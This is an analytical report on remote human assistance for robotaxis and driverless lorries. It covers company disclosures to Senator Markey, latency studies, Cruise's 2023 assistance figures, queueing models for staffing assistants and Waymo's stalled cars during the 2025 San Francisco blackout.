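Many requests close early because the vehicle gets a better view as it drives on. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 56 metres in five seconds, so it can settle a question about distant cones within seconds. In other cases, the obstacle moves. According to Waymo's explainer, changes around the car can resolve the situation before the assistant replies, or alter what the car should do next.

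Motional's cars usually stop before asking for help, which leaves them fewer ways to resolve the question themselves. A stopped car is less likely to get a new view of the scene that helps, though a vehicle blocking it may still drive off. If remote help fails, the car stays stopped in its minimal risk condition, and Motional may send somebody to it.

A vehicle may have to make itself safe without help if the assistant doesn't respond or the connection fails. Aurora requires that its lorries remain safe if an assistant fails to respond for any reason. A lorry on a freeway might pull off the road, for example. When a Motional car loses its connection during a session, it moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. Nuro's vehicles also bring themselves to a safe state after a total loss of connection.

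Waymo tells its assistants to escalate when latency becomes significant, and its vehicles look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. If an operations centre fails, software reassigns its work to another centre. Zoox can also transfer sessions between centres. These transfers keep assistance available during a fire drill or power cut at one site, but they do not help a vehicle that has lost its mobile connection.

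The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sees these automatic stops as evidence that the vehicles rely on timely information from humans. That is partly right, but a vehicle that can stop safely by itself needs the information to finish its trip rather than to avoid a crash. The office also points out that the companies' argument assumes the vehicle can always reach a safe stopping place without advice. This is harder in a lane beside roadworks or an emergency scene than on a road with an empty shoulder.

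### What seven companies allow

The table below lists the arrangements the companies described in their letters of February and March 2026, along with latency figures that some of them later sent to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The latencies are one-way, and the companies may have measured them differently.

| Company | What assistants can send | Direct control | Where assistants work | Latency |
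|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and advice | None | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggested or approved driving choices | None | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approval of a plan, another path, or a direction to move or stop | None | Las Vegas | 300 ms from car to assistant; 80 ms back |
| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | None | United States; cities not given | 200 ms |
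| Tesla | Advice, changes of path or destination, short nudges, door commands and system reboots | Yes, taken at 2 mph or less and capped at 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answers, lane requests and proposed paths | A 2 mph tool for clearing a lane; never used outside training | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres and 250 ms from abroad |
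| Zoox | Assessments of the scene and suggested paths | None | Several US centres | Worst case 333 ms; no average published |

Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for police, firefighters or a Tesla employee to reach it. The ADS must first grant access, and the software checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla writes in one passage of its letter that staff can take control at up to 2 miles per hour, but in another that they can begin only when the car is stationary.

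Waymo has a tool for a similar problem on fast roads, where a car may stop in the lane next to the shoulder. A trained member of its US-based Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour, with its steering held at a fixed angle. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

The tool is hard to reconcile with Waymo's claim that no human can start driving one of its vehicles remotely, because a person who chooses when the car moves and at what steering angle seems to be doing part of the driving task. Waymo could reply that the ADS still carries out the movement and watches for obstacles, but it does not explain in its letter how the two divide the work. Tesla's arrangement differs more clearly in practice, since its staff can steer and can go five times as fast, and Tesla does not claim that they have never done so.

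### Why latency matters more for driving

A remote driver sees where the car was a fraction of a second ago, turns the wheel, and waits another fraction of a second for the car to respond. The same delay affects every correction that follows. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car? (2024)* links this constant work, done with a reduced sense of the surroundings, to a higher chance of errors and accidents.

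When an assistant gives advice, the network delay matters only once in each direction. Suppose the assistant needs five seconds to understand a scene and reply. At Waymo's median latencies, an answer from an American centre would reach the vehicle about 5.3 seconds after the images were taken, and one from the Philippines about 5.5 seconds after. Even with no network delay, the answer would be based on a view five seconds old, so safety depends on the vehicle checking the answer against the current scene.

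No assistant could read and answer a question within a few hundred milliseconds. This weakens the concern, raised by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, that so short a time could decide the outcome of an emergency. The concern would be justified if a vehicle relied on remote advice to avoid an imminent collision, but Waymo and Zoox both deny that their vehicles do.

The office and Waymo also disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo argues that the layout of the network matters much more, since its two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replies that the overseas latency is two-thirds higher. Distance alone probably does explain at least half of the extra 100 milliseconds, because light in optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines. The extra delay is still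 small compared with the time a person takes to answer a request for advice.

### Where the 300 millisecond warning comes from

Markey's office warned that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that no research had identified a dangerous level for remote assistance. The warning came from a simulator study, which *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes in detail. Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in front of three monitors to drive a course marked with pylons, follow a winding road and park between two vehicles. They repeated each task with different delays, which the researchers added separately to the picture and to the controls. The equipment added another 67 milliseconds.

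The table gives median results. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire on how demanding people found the task.

| Delay added each way | Added round trip | Speed on pylon course | Speed on winding road | Speed while parking | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20.1 km/h | 38.3 km/h | 4.3 km/h | 4.5 |
| 150 ms | 300 ms | 17.9 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 7.5 |
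| 300 ms | 600 ms | 14.9 km/h | 31.4 km/h | 4.0 km/h | 13.0 |

On the pylon course, people slowed down and steered more sharply even with the smaller delay. With the larger one, they also left their lane significantly more often. On the winding road, only the larger delay made much difference to how well they drove. Neither delay had a significant effect on parking. Neumeier concluded that a round trip below 300 milliseconds should be enough for trained remote drivers, but described the results as first tendencies because the study used few participants and scenarios.

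The "300 milliseconds" in this study can mean either a one-way delay or a round trip, which affects how the companies' figures compare with it. Waymo's one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its American centres is half the warning level, but a round trip would take about 300 milliseconds if both directions were equally slow. The same calculation gives 500 milliseconds from the Philippines and 400 for Nuro. Motional's two directions add up to 380. Only the ordinary range for May Mobility, which does not allow remote driving, would fall below Neumeier's limit for remote driving, at 200 to 280 milliseconds.

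Tesla does allow remote driving, but disclosed no latency. Its speed cap of 10 miles per hour (about 16 kilometres per hour) does not by itself show that the delay is harmless, because the cap is within the range of speeds that people reached on the pylon course, where delay clearly made driving harder. With a round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds, a car would travel about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour before the operator saw the effect of a command, and less than 30 centimetres at 2 miles per hour. However, Tesla's operators have training that the participants lacked, and moving a car out of a junction may need less steering than driving through a line of pylons.

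A newer simulator experiment had more mixed results. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) had 25 people drive past pedestrians, roadworks and rolling obstacles under different delays and levels of video quality. When the added delay rose from 100 to 300 milliseconds, drivers changed steering direction more often, which suggests they were making more corrections. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were rare, and the data were consistent with anything from a 31% fall to a more than sevenfold increase.

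The equipment in this experiment took about 413 milliseconds to show the effect of a steering command before the researchers added any delay. They therefore compared long delays with longer ones and could not show whether a fast connection is safe. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also report higher heart rates with more delay and argue that a system could use such signals to detect an overloaded operator. In their table, however, the time between heartbeats increases as heart rate rises, when it should decrease. This inconsistency needs to be resolved before anyone bases a warning system on these data.

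Latency may also be much worse at times than the average indicates. Neumeier measured mobile networks from moving cars in Germany and found remote driving possible in principle, but network performance varied too much for a system to rely on it at all times. May Mobility's worst-case latency is at least three and a half times its ordinary latency. A remote assistant can wait for a poor connection to improve while the vehicle stands still or drives itself, but a remote driver needs the vehicle to detect the problem and stop.

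### The people who answer

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants outside the United States. Roughly half of its assistants work in the Philippines, through contractors whom Waymo supervises. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and are trained in the road rules of the places they serve. Waymo reserves the most complex events for its Event Response Team, which also collects the data that regulators require after a crash.

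The arrangement drew objections in Congress. Markey's office argued that anyone who influences a car on American roads should normally hold an American licence. Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate, citing road safety and national security, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A licence is an indirect measure of whether somebody can interpret a scene through a camera, though local knowledge matters for some questions, such as what a driver must do near a school bus. Motional employs a few assistants who cannot obtain a licence because of a physical disability, which Markey's office treated as quite different from Waymo's policy. A test on the questions an assistant will answer seems more relevant than either country's licence.

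Waymo says its assistants attend lectures, watch experienced colleagues and practise on recordings of real events, then take a certification test for each type of request. They have to recertify every six months. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility starts trainees on simulations, then moves them to live vehicles, first away from public roads and then on public roads under supervision. Tesla's trainees learn in a classroom and behind the wheel.

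Working hours vary more between companies than training does. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row, to support lorries that run around the clock. May Mobility's assistants do just under seven hours of active work a day and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. A typical Tesla shift has seven and a half hours of active work, and assistants work no more than five days in a row. Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts and lets assistants log out when they are tired, and software then sends their requests to others. Long shifts may be safe if requests are rare, but a quiet shift can make it harder to stay alert. None of these companies published data on how errors change over a shift.

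Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and handling time, and withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake until the person has retrained. Motional counts successful sessions and measures the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed is reasonable when a car is blocking a street, but it could encourage an assistant to approve a plan before looking properly. Neither company disclosed how long it expects an answer to take or how often its assistants answer incorrectly.

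## What the 2023 Cruise figures meant

None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey in 2026 revealed how far their vehicles drive between requests for help. Cruise had done so in November 2023 in response to bad publicity, and had also given the share of time its cars spent in remote assistance and the number of cars per assistant. A month earlier, one of its cars had run over and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's driverless permit, and Cruise then stopped its driverless services everywhere. The New York Times reported soon afterwards that Cruise workers intervened to help a car every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

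Some commentators took this to mean that Cruise had replaced each driver with more than one remote supervisor. Cruise's figures suggest it had far fewer remote assistants than that, but they don't include how often a person had to answer a car's request for help.

### The report and the reply

The Times wrote that staff frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car" after it signalled a problem, a phrase quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on the discussion site Hacker News, in a post largely reproduced in Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet’s human remote assistance system*. Vogt did not dispute the mileage, but he said it measured how often the cars started a remote assistance session. Many sessions ended before a person looked at anything, because the cars asked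 for help before they were certain to need it and then resolved the problem themselves. Many others were checks, lasting seconds, that it was all right to proceed. Some took longer, with an assistant guiding the car through a tricky situation. He said the cars were in remote assistance for 2–4% of their time in driverless mode.

Tiffany Testo, a Cruise spokesperson, then told the broadcaster CNBC that a session typically began every 4 to 5 miles and that there was typically one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. She said the assistants helped cars find their way and did not control them remotely. According to Gizmodo, their initial training took two weeks, compared with the roughly 60 days that Motional reported in 2026.

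Teslarati treats the figure of 4 to 5 miles as a correction of the Times. Both ranges end at 5 miles, but a car that requests help every 2.5 miles, the low end of the Times range, makes 60% more requests than one that does so every 4 miles. The difference between the ranges could come from different months, streets or software versions. Cruise gave the press only averages, which are not enough to determine the cause.

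### How long a session lasted

The frequency of sessions and the share of time they took up can be checked against each other. If m is the number of miles between sessions, v is the average speed in miles per hour and f is the share of time in assistance, the average session lasts

D = f × m / v hours.

Cruise did not give an average speed. The table assumes 10 miles per hour, a plausible figure for city driving that includes stops at traffic lights.

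| Miles between sessions | Time between the starts of sessions | Average session at 2% of the time | Average session at 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (lower end of the Times range) | 15 minutes | 18 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 4 | 24 minutes | 29 seconds | 58 seconds |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 36 seconds | 72 seconds |

Based on Cruise's own mileage, an average session lasted roughly 30 to 70 seconds, or about 20 to 50 seconds at 15 miles per hour. Both ranges are believable times for reading a scene and replying, so the company's figures are at least consistent with each other.

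Session lengths probably varied widely around the average. If half the sessions ended by themselves after 5 seconds and the overall average was 50 seconds, the other half would have averaged 95 seconds, which is long enough for an assistant to guide a car around a blocked lane. Vogt's account of quick checks and the Times account of frequent interventions could therefore describe the same operation.

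A ratio of one assistant to 15 to 20 cars is also consistent with the other figures. If each car spent 2% of its time in assistance, 15 cars would keep one assistant busy for 30% of a shift. At 4%, 20 cars would keep the assistant busy for 80% of it. At 10 miles per hour, each car would start 2 to 2.5 sessions an hour, so 15 to 20 cars would start 30 to 50, or one every 72 to 120 seconds. These are upper limits on the workload, since some sessions ended before anybody looked and the 2–4% may include time that requests spent waiting.

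Gizmodo's subheading claimed that the assistance centre was "helping out pretty much all the time". The centre was probably helping at least one car almost all the time, but no single car was getting help that often. With 200 cars on the road, an average of four to eight would be in a session at any moment.

### Who the 1.5 workers were

According to a 2024 essay in Fortune, Cruise had more people in a remote operations centre than driverless cars on the road. That doesn't fit with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, even after allowing for shifts. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one assistant's position around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for leave, training and breaks. Each position serves 15 to 20 cars, so the company would employ between 0.21 and 0.33 assistants per car. The Times figure was 1.5 workers per car, so assistants would make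 up about 14–22% of those workers.

The total number of workers is less certain because the Times wording is ambiguous. The newspaper wrote that half of Cruise's 400 cars were in San Francisco, and then that "those vehicles" had 1.5 workers each. "Those vehicles" could mean all 400 cars, which gives 600 workers, or the 200 in San Francisco, which gives 300. Gary Marcus, in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, quoted the sentence about workers without the one about San Francisco.

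Other counts of the fleet differ too. Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023) reported that Cruise had taken 950 driverless cars off the road. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III* (2023) that Cruise had operated 300 for a while, then cut back to 150 after safety problems. He was describing his rides in San Francisco, so his numbers may cover only that city. The Axios number may include cars that Cruise was testing with a person on board.

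The next table applies both staffing ratios to each possible fleet. It counts every car as being on the road at all hours, which overstates the number of assistants.

| Cars | Workers at 1.5 per car | Assistants on duty | Assistants employed for round-the-clock cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 225 | 8–10 | about 35–50 |
| 200 | 300 | 10–14 | about 40–70 |
| 400 | 600 | 20–27 | about 85–135 |
| 950 | 1,425 | 48–64 | about 200–320 |

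In every row, assistants are less than a quarter of the workers. Their share would be higher if the Times meant that 300 workers supported the San Francisco cars, and if those 300 included the assistants for all 400 cars. Assistants would then be 85 to 135 of the 300, or 28–45%, which is still less than half.

A December article in Fortune (2024) describes the large workforce that a robotaxi service needs, including contract workers who manage and test the cars, deal with damage or help cars that get stuck. Cruise's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle probably covered people like these, who kept the service running from day to day, and left out engineers. It cannot have covered the whole company, because Cruise had 4,000 employees at one point.

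### Four measures of help

The dispute over the mileage figure was harder to settle because people used it to stand for four different things:

- requests per mile, which count every time a car asks for help
- answered requests per mile, which count only those where a human replied before the car resolved the matter itself
- the share of time in assistance, which depends on how long sessions last as well as how many there are
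- the share of answers that changed the vehicle's plan, which leaves out answers that merely confirmed it

Cruise published figures for the first and third. For the second, Vogt said only that "many" sessions ended without a person, and he gave no figure for the fourth. The missing figures matter a great deal because two fleets could each drive 900 miles, ask for help every 4.5 miles and spend 3% of the time in assistance, yet differ on the other two measures.

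| | Fleet that mostly checks | Fleet that mostly needs guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 200 |
| Answered requests | 80 | 180 |
| Miles per answered request | 11.3 | 5 |
| Answers that changed the plan | 8 | 108 |
| Miles per changed plan | 112.5 | 8.3 |

Both fleets match what Cruise disclosed, but people change the second fleet's plans more than 13 times as often. Vogt's description sounds closer to the first fleet, and the Times account to the second. Cruise could have largely settled which one its own fleet resembled by publishing the number of answered requests. The company was under heavy pressure and had good reason to publish a flattering number, so its silence is some evidence that the number was unflattering. That evidence is weak because Cruise may not have had a figure ready or may have regarded it as a trade secret.

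Even the fourth measure can understate how much cars depend on assistants. Suppose a car has stopped behind a lorry and plans to pass it, but must wait for permission. An assistant who approves has not changed the plan, but the car would still be behind the lorry without the approval. The quick checks Vogt described, which confirmed that it was all right to proceed, may include cases like this. To interpret them, an outsider would also need to know how often the car would have carried on without a reply.

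The share of time in assistance has a different weakness, because it falls when assistants work faster. If Cruise had cut its average session from 50 seconds to 25, the share would have halved with no improvement in the cars. A small share also doesn't guarantee safety, since assistants can give a wrong answer as quickly as a right one.

Later accounts confused these measures, some understating and others overstating how often the cars needed help. Brooks wrote in 2023 that human operators were intervening in "almost 5 percent of the rides". He seems to have applied Cruise's figure of 2–4% of time to rides. If a typical ride covers 3 miles and a session starts every 4.5 miles, there are two sessions for every three rides. About half of all rides would then include at least one session, if sessions occur at random. Although Brooks was critical of Cruise, his figure made its cars look much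 less dependent on help than the company's own numbers did. After General Motors had abandoned the business, Gizmodo was still reporting that the cars "required human intervention" at least once every 2.5 to 5 miles, although Vogt had said that this figure included requests no human answered.

### Does frequent help mean limited autonomy?

Brooks and Marcus both saw the Times report as evidence that Cruise's cars were much less autonomous than the company had suggested. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical of driverless cars, says Brooks was perhaps the first to notice the significance of the mileage figure. In his annual review of his technology predictions, Brooks (2025) keeps his comment from a year earlier that Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS", he wrote, adding that one had to assume the same of Waymo unless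 it clearly said otherwise.

This verdict depends more on how Brooks defines a self-driving car than on the figures. He defines it as one that goes where it is told with no further human control inputs, and he counts remote advice as an input, so a car that received advice even once a year would not qualify. Under the J3016 standard, a Level 4 car may receive advice every mile, as long as it does the driving itself. The frequency of advice has more bearing on what the cars could do without help and on what the help costs.

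Marcus wrote that it was starting to feel as if "all hell would break loose" if the cars were left to their own devices. He added the fair caveat that nobody outside Cruise yet knew what the numbers referred to, and that the interventions might be for minor things. By Cruise's figures, 200 cars averaging 10 miles per hour would make 400 to 500 requests an hour. If one request in ten came from a car that could not continue without an answer, a loss of all assistance would leave 40 to 50 more cars stuck in the first hour. According to Gizmodo, about 20 Cruise cars blocked traffic in San Francisco for nearly two hours in 2022, so Marcus's fear is a reasonable prediction about traffic. It is a much weaker prediction about crashes, because a car that stops when it gets no answer is usually a nuisance rather than a danger.

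Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's driverless car project in its early years, argued in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* (2023) that asking for help a few times an hour was not a safety matter and did not harm the business. The arithmetic mostly supports him on the business. Marcus had written that no commercial product could make a profit if it needed remote operators "anything like that often", but the wage bill also depends on how long the help takes and how many cars share an assistant. If an assistant costs as much per hour as a taxi driver, one assistant for 15 to 20 cars costs 5–7% as much as a driver in each.

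In another essay, *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus argued that Cruise was, for the time being, losing money rather than saving it, because it had more support workers than vehicles. This argument is stronger because it counts the whole support staff, who all need paying. But having more workers than cars does not by itself mean that a driverless service uses more labour than a taxi company. At 40 hours a week each, 1.5 workers provide 60 hours of work per car. A taxi that is on the road for 100 hours a week needs 100 hours of driving, plus cleaning and repairs. Cruise would have used less labour per car than a taxi company if its cars worked such long hours, and probably more if they worked only 40. The Times and Cruise figures do not include hours on the road.

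Marcus was right that Cruise was losing a lot of money. Hetzner (2023), in *GM boss Mary Barra’s high-tech bet unraveling after Kyle Vogt departs*, reported that it lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023. Vogt's main claim was that assistance was already rare enough that reducing it much further would bring no "huge cost benefit". If Cruise employed 85 to 135 assistants at an assumed $100,000 a year each, they would have cost about $6 million to $10 million over those nine months. That is at most roughly half of one percent of the loss, so eliminating every request would have made almost no difference to Cruise's finances that year.

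Vogt's claim holds less well for a large fleet. At Cruise's ratio, 100,000 cars would need 5,000 to 6,700 assistants on duty at once, and a company would have good reason to reduce that number even if the cost per car stayed the same. His argument also covered only wages, leaving out problems such as delays to passengers and the risk that many cars will need help at the same time.

Vogt's position was more than an excuse for the Times, because he had expressed it before the dispute. When an interviewer asked whether he could foresee removing remote human oversight from the fleet, he answered "Why?", according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*. Silicon UK's *Self-Driving Cars ‘May Require Human Element In Long Term’* quotes him as saying that a human overseer could give customers "peace of mind". He seems to have regarded human help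 as a permanent and useful part of the service. That view is coherent, but it differs considerably from the idea of a car that needs no human help, and the public had little information about how much help the cars were getting.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Marcus that remote operators could well be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving". Vogt had talked about the operators to reporters, and Marcus himself wrote that everybody knew about them, but outsiders did not know how often the cars used them or for what. Cummings's remark is still fairly accurate on that point, since none of the seven companies told Markey how often a human answers.

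Waymo argued to Markey that raw counts of requests are "not material". The two imaginary fleets above partly support this, because they have the same count but very different needs. But a raw count still puts an upper limit on how often people respond. If a car sends a request every 4 to 5 miles, people cannot be answering it more often than that. The count also determines how much work reaches the operations centre when the cars cannot resolve the requests themselves.

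An upper limit would help Waymo answer some of its critics. In January 2025, Brooks wrote that driverless services in general reportedly needed remote help every one to two miles, but he didn't name the reports. At 10 miles per hour, that would be 5 to 10 inputs an hour for each car. Waymo had roughly 43 vehicles per assistant on duty in February 2026, so each assistant would have to handle one every 8 to 17 seconds. People could hardly answer them all with any care at that rate, so the claim is either wrong for Waymo's later fleet or includes requests that the cars resolved themselves. Waymo could show which by publishing its counts of requests and answers.

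Without those counts, even a passenger may not know when a person has helped. Brooks describes a ride in 2024 in which his Waymo pulled in behind a large lorry with flashing lights and green cones around it. The car waited for a long time, then drove around the lorry in the next lane. He guessed that a remote operator had told it to go, but he could not be sure from inside the car.

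## How many assistants a fleet needs

A fleet needs enough remote assistants to keep cars from standing in the street waiting for help, but not so many that the company pays people to sit idle. The right number depends on how often requests arrive, how long each takes to answer, how long a car can reasonably wait, and whether requests arrive independently of one another. On an ordinary day they more or less do, since roadworks in Phoenix are unrelated to a double-parked van in Los Angeles. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars met the same problem within a few hours and sent requests faster than the assistants could answer them.

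### Requests as a queue

Call centres estimate their staffing with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. Let λ be the number of requests that people must answer in an hour, and μ the number that one assistant could answer in an hour of continuous work. The offered load is

A = λ / μ.

If 2,400 requests arrive in an hour and each takes 30 seconds, then μ is 120 and A is 20. On average, 20 assistants would be busy if no request ever had to wait. If a company put exactly 20 on duty, however, the queue would keep growing, because requests arrive irregularly and assistants can't use idle time from a quiet minute to handle requests in a busy one.

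With N assistants on duty, each is busy for a share A/N of the time, which is their utilisation. The chance that a new request has to wait is

P(wait) = T / (S + T), where T = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

and S is the sum of A^i / i! for every i from 0 to N − 1. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary widely around their average. The table applies it to three fleets, each with the smallest staff that keeps the chance of waiting below 10%.

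| Requests per hour, at 30 seconds each | Offered load | Assistants needed | Spare assistants | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 2,400 | 20 | 27 | 7 | 74% |
| 24,000 | 200 | 221 | 21 | 90% |

The largest fleet has 100 times the work of the smallest but needs only seven times as many spare assistants. Random peaks and lulls in requests from different cars partly cancel out, so fluctuations in the total workload grow roughly with its square root. A company can therefore assign more cars to each assistant as its fleet grows, even if each car needs help as often as before.

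The saving makes a large pool more vulnerable to surges in requests. If requests rise by 15%, the smallest fleet has a load of 2.3 for its five assistants and is barely affected. The largest has a load of 230 for 221 assistants, so its queue grows until the surge ends.

Goodall cites his own estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. He assumes that a vehicle needs help once every 397 hours and that each case takes five minutes. With about 12 million vehicles on the road at a time, about 2,400 operators would be busy on average, so most of the 19,072 cover shifts and, presumably, busy hours.

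The estimate is probably far too low for a robotaxi fleet. The figure of 397 hours comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagements in California, when the cars had test drivers. A disengagement is a switch to manual driving, and a car can send many requests for help without one. Cruise's cars started a session about every half hour if they averaged 10 miles per hour. At that rate, and with the same five minutes per case, about two million cases would be open at once nationwide.

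### What Waymo's ratio leaves open

In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty, 3,000 vehicles, and more than 4 million miles driven a week. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, or roughly 340 for each assistant on duty.

How often people answer requests then depends on how long each answer takes and how busy the assistants are, and Waymo has published neither. If assistants spend half their time answering requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, each assistant answers 60 an hour, and the fleet gets one answer for every 5.7 miles it drives. The next table varies both assumptions.

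| Average time per case | Miles per answered request if assistants are busy 50% of the time | If they are busy 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2.8 | 14 |
| 30 seconds | 5.7 | 28 |
| 60 seconds | 11 | 57 |

The same staffing ratio could therefore mean help every 3 miles or every 57. Queueing theory raises the lower figure a little. By the Erlang formula, a pool of 70 assistants can have about 58 busy on average before more than 10% of requests have to wait. At 30 seconds a case, they would answer one request every 3.4 miles. The ratio sets no upper limit on the distance between requests, because a cautious company may keep many more assistants on duty than an average hour requires.

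The calculation also spreads the miles evenly over the week, although people take more taxis on a Saturday evening than at four in the morning. The 70 people include the Event Response Team, so fewer may be available for ordinary questions.

Ratios from different companies are hard to compare unless the companies count the same things. Waymo's 70 assistants are those on duty at a given moment, but its 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or being repaired. If 60% of the vehicles were on the road at that moment, each assistant would have about 26 active cars. Cruise's ratio of one assistant for 15 to 20 driverless cars may have included only cars in service. In that case, most of the gap between the two companies would come from counting different sets of cars. Counting every assistant a company employs would change the ratio again, because assistants work in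 shifts.

In March 2026, Waymo told a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, that it had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, records that Waymo declined at the same hearing to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published the two figures needed to calculate an overall ratio, so the committee presumably wanted something more specific, such as the number of cars on the road per assistant on the night of the blackout.

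### When requests arrive together

The Erlang formula assumes that requests arrive independently of one another. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) study how staffing needs change when one event causes many requests at once.

Daw and colleagues consider a form of assistance in which a vehicle approaching an uncertain situation reports its position and surroundings, and software simulates a range of things that might happen next. Different people each answer one simulated scene, and the vehicle receives a small set of answers before it reaches the spot. A bigger batch of scenes is safer, because it covers more unlikely futures and lets several people answer the same one, but a single car can then occupy dozens of people for a moment. Waymo assigns each request to one assistant, so its ordinary requests do not come in batches of this kind. The mathematics still applies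 to batches of requests with any common cause, and Daw and colleagues mention disasters as another source of large batches.

Jobs that arrive in batches make the workload vary more around its average, but they don't change the average itself. If batches arrive at rate λ and contain an average of b jobs, the utilisation of N assistants is λb / (Nμ), the same as if the jobs had arrived singly. For batches of a fixed size k that arrive at random, with enough assistants that no job waits, a standard result is that the number of busy assistants has a variance of A(k + 1)/2, where A is the offered load. With an offered load of 20 and single requests, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and a company that wants to cover two standard deviations above the average needs 29 assistants. If the same work arrives in batches of 10, the standard deviation is about 10.5 and the company needs 41.

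A manager must also choose a service target. One option is that at least one request in a new batch starts immediately, and a stricter one is that all of them do. The two targets are the same when requests arrive one at a time. If 20 of 27 assistants are busy when a batch of 10 requests arrives, seven start immediately and three wait, so the centre meets the first target but misses the second.

To calculate staffing for very large batches of jobs, Daw and colleagues replace the queue with a mathematical model of a reservoir, in which the water level represents the number of unfinished jobs. Each batch raises the level suddenly. While some assistants are free, the level falls faster when it is higher, because more assistants are working. Once all of them are busy, it falls at a fixed rate.

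They combine this model with California's disengagement reports for 2018 and data on taxis in New York and Los Angeles. They conclude that remote help already required far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car, which is plausible because a safety driver is occupied for the whole trip. But their staffing formulas assume that the batches arrive independently and at a steady average rate. That assumption also fails in a city-wide emergency, because the same cars can request help again at each new junction for hours.

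Goodall gives an extreme case in which every vehicle on the road in Boston at a given moment, about 147,000 by his estimate, needs a remote driver at once. These vehicles would outnumber his 19,072 operators for the entire country by almost eight to one, even if every operator were on shift.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. The utility, PG&E, told Smart Cities Dive that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers.

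Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and sometimes also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe and appropriate to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout began, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that these requests came in a "concentrated spike", which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

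Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 January in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. According to the filing, the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours with traffic signals that had lost power. At about 3 p.m. the company called some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for assistance rose well above their usual volume and responses slowed, so some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended rides and began to park its cars or send them back to their depots.

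Waymo usually says, as it told Senator Markey, that a car keeps driving while it waits for an answer and mostly resolves the question itself. According to the filing, however, cars at dark traffic signals "wait until their requests are addressed". Such a request is closer to asking permission, and a slow answer keeps the car stopped.

City records suggest the trouble started before the surge in requests. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, reports that the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so other units could get in. Emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at about 3 p.m.

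An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and 5:55 to ask when a field team would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 the city sent firefighters to a building fire near Grant Avenue and messaged the companies to keep their cars away, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire engines. A dispatcher who called at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

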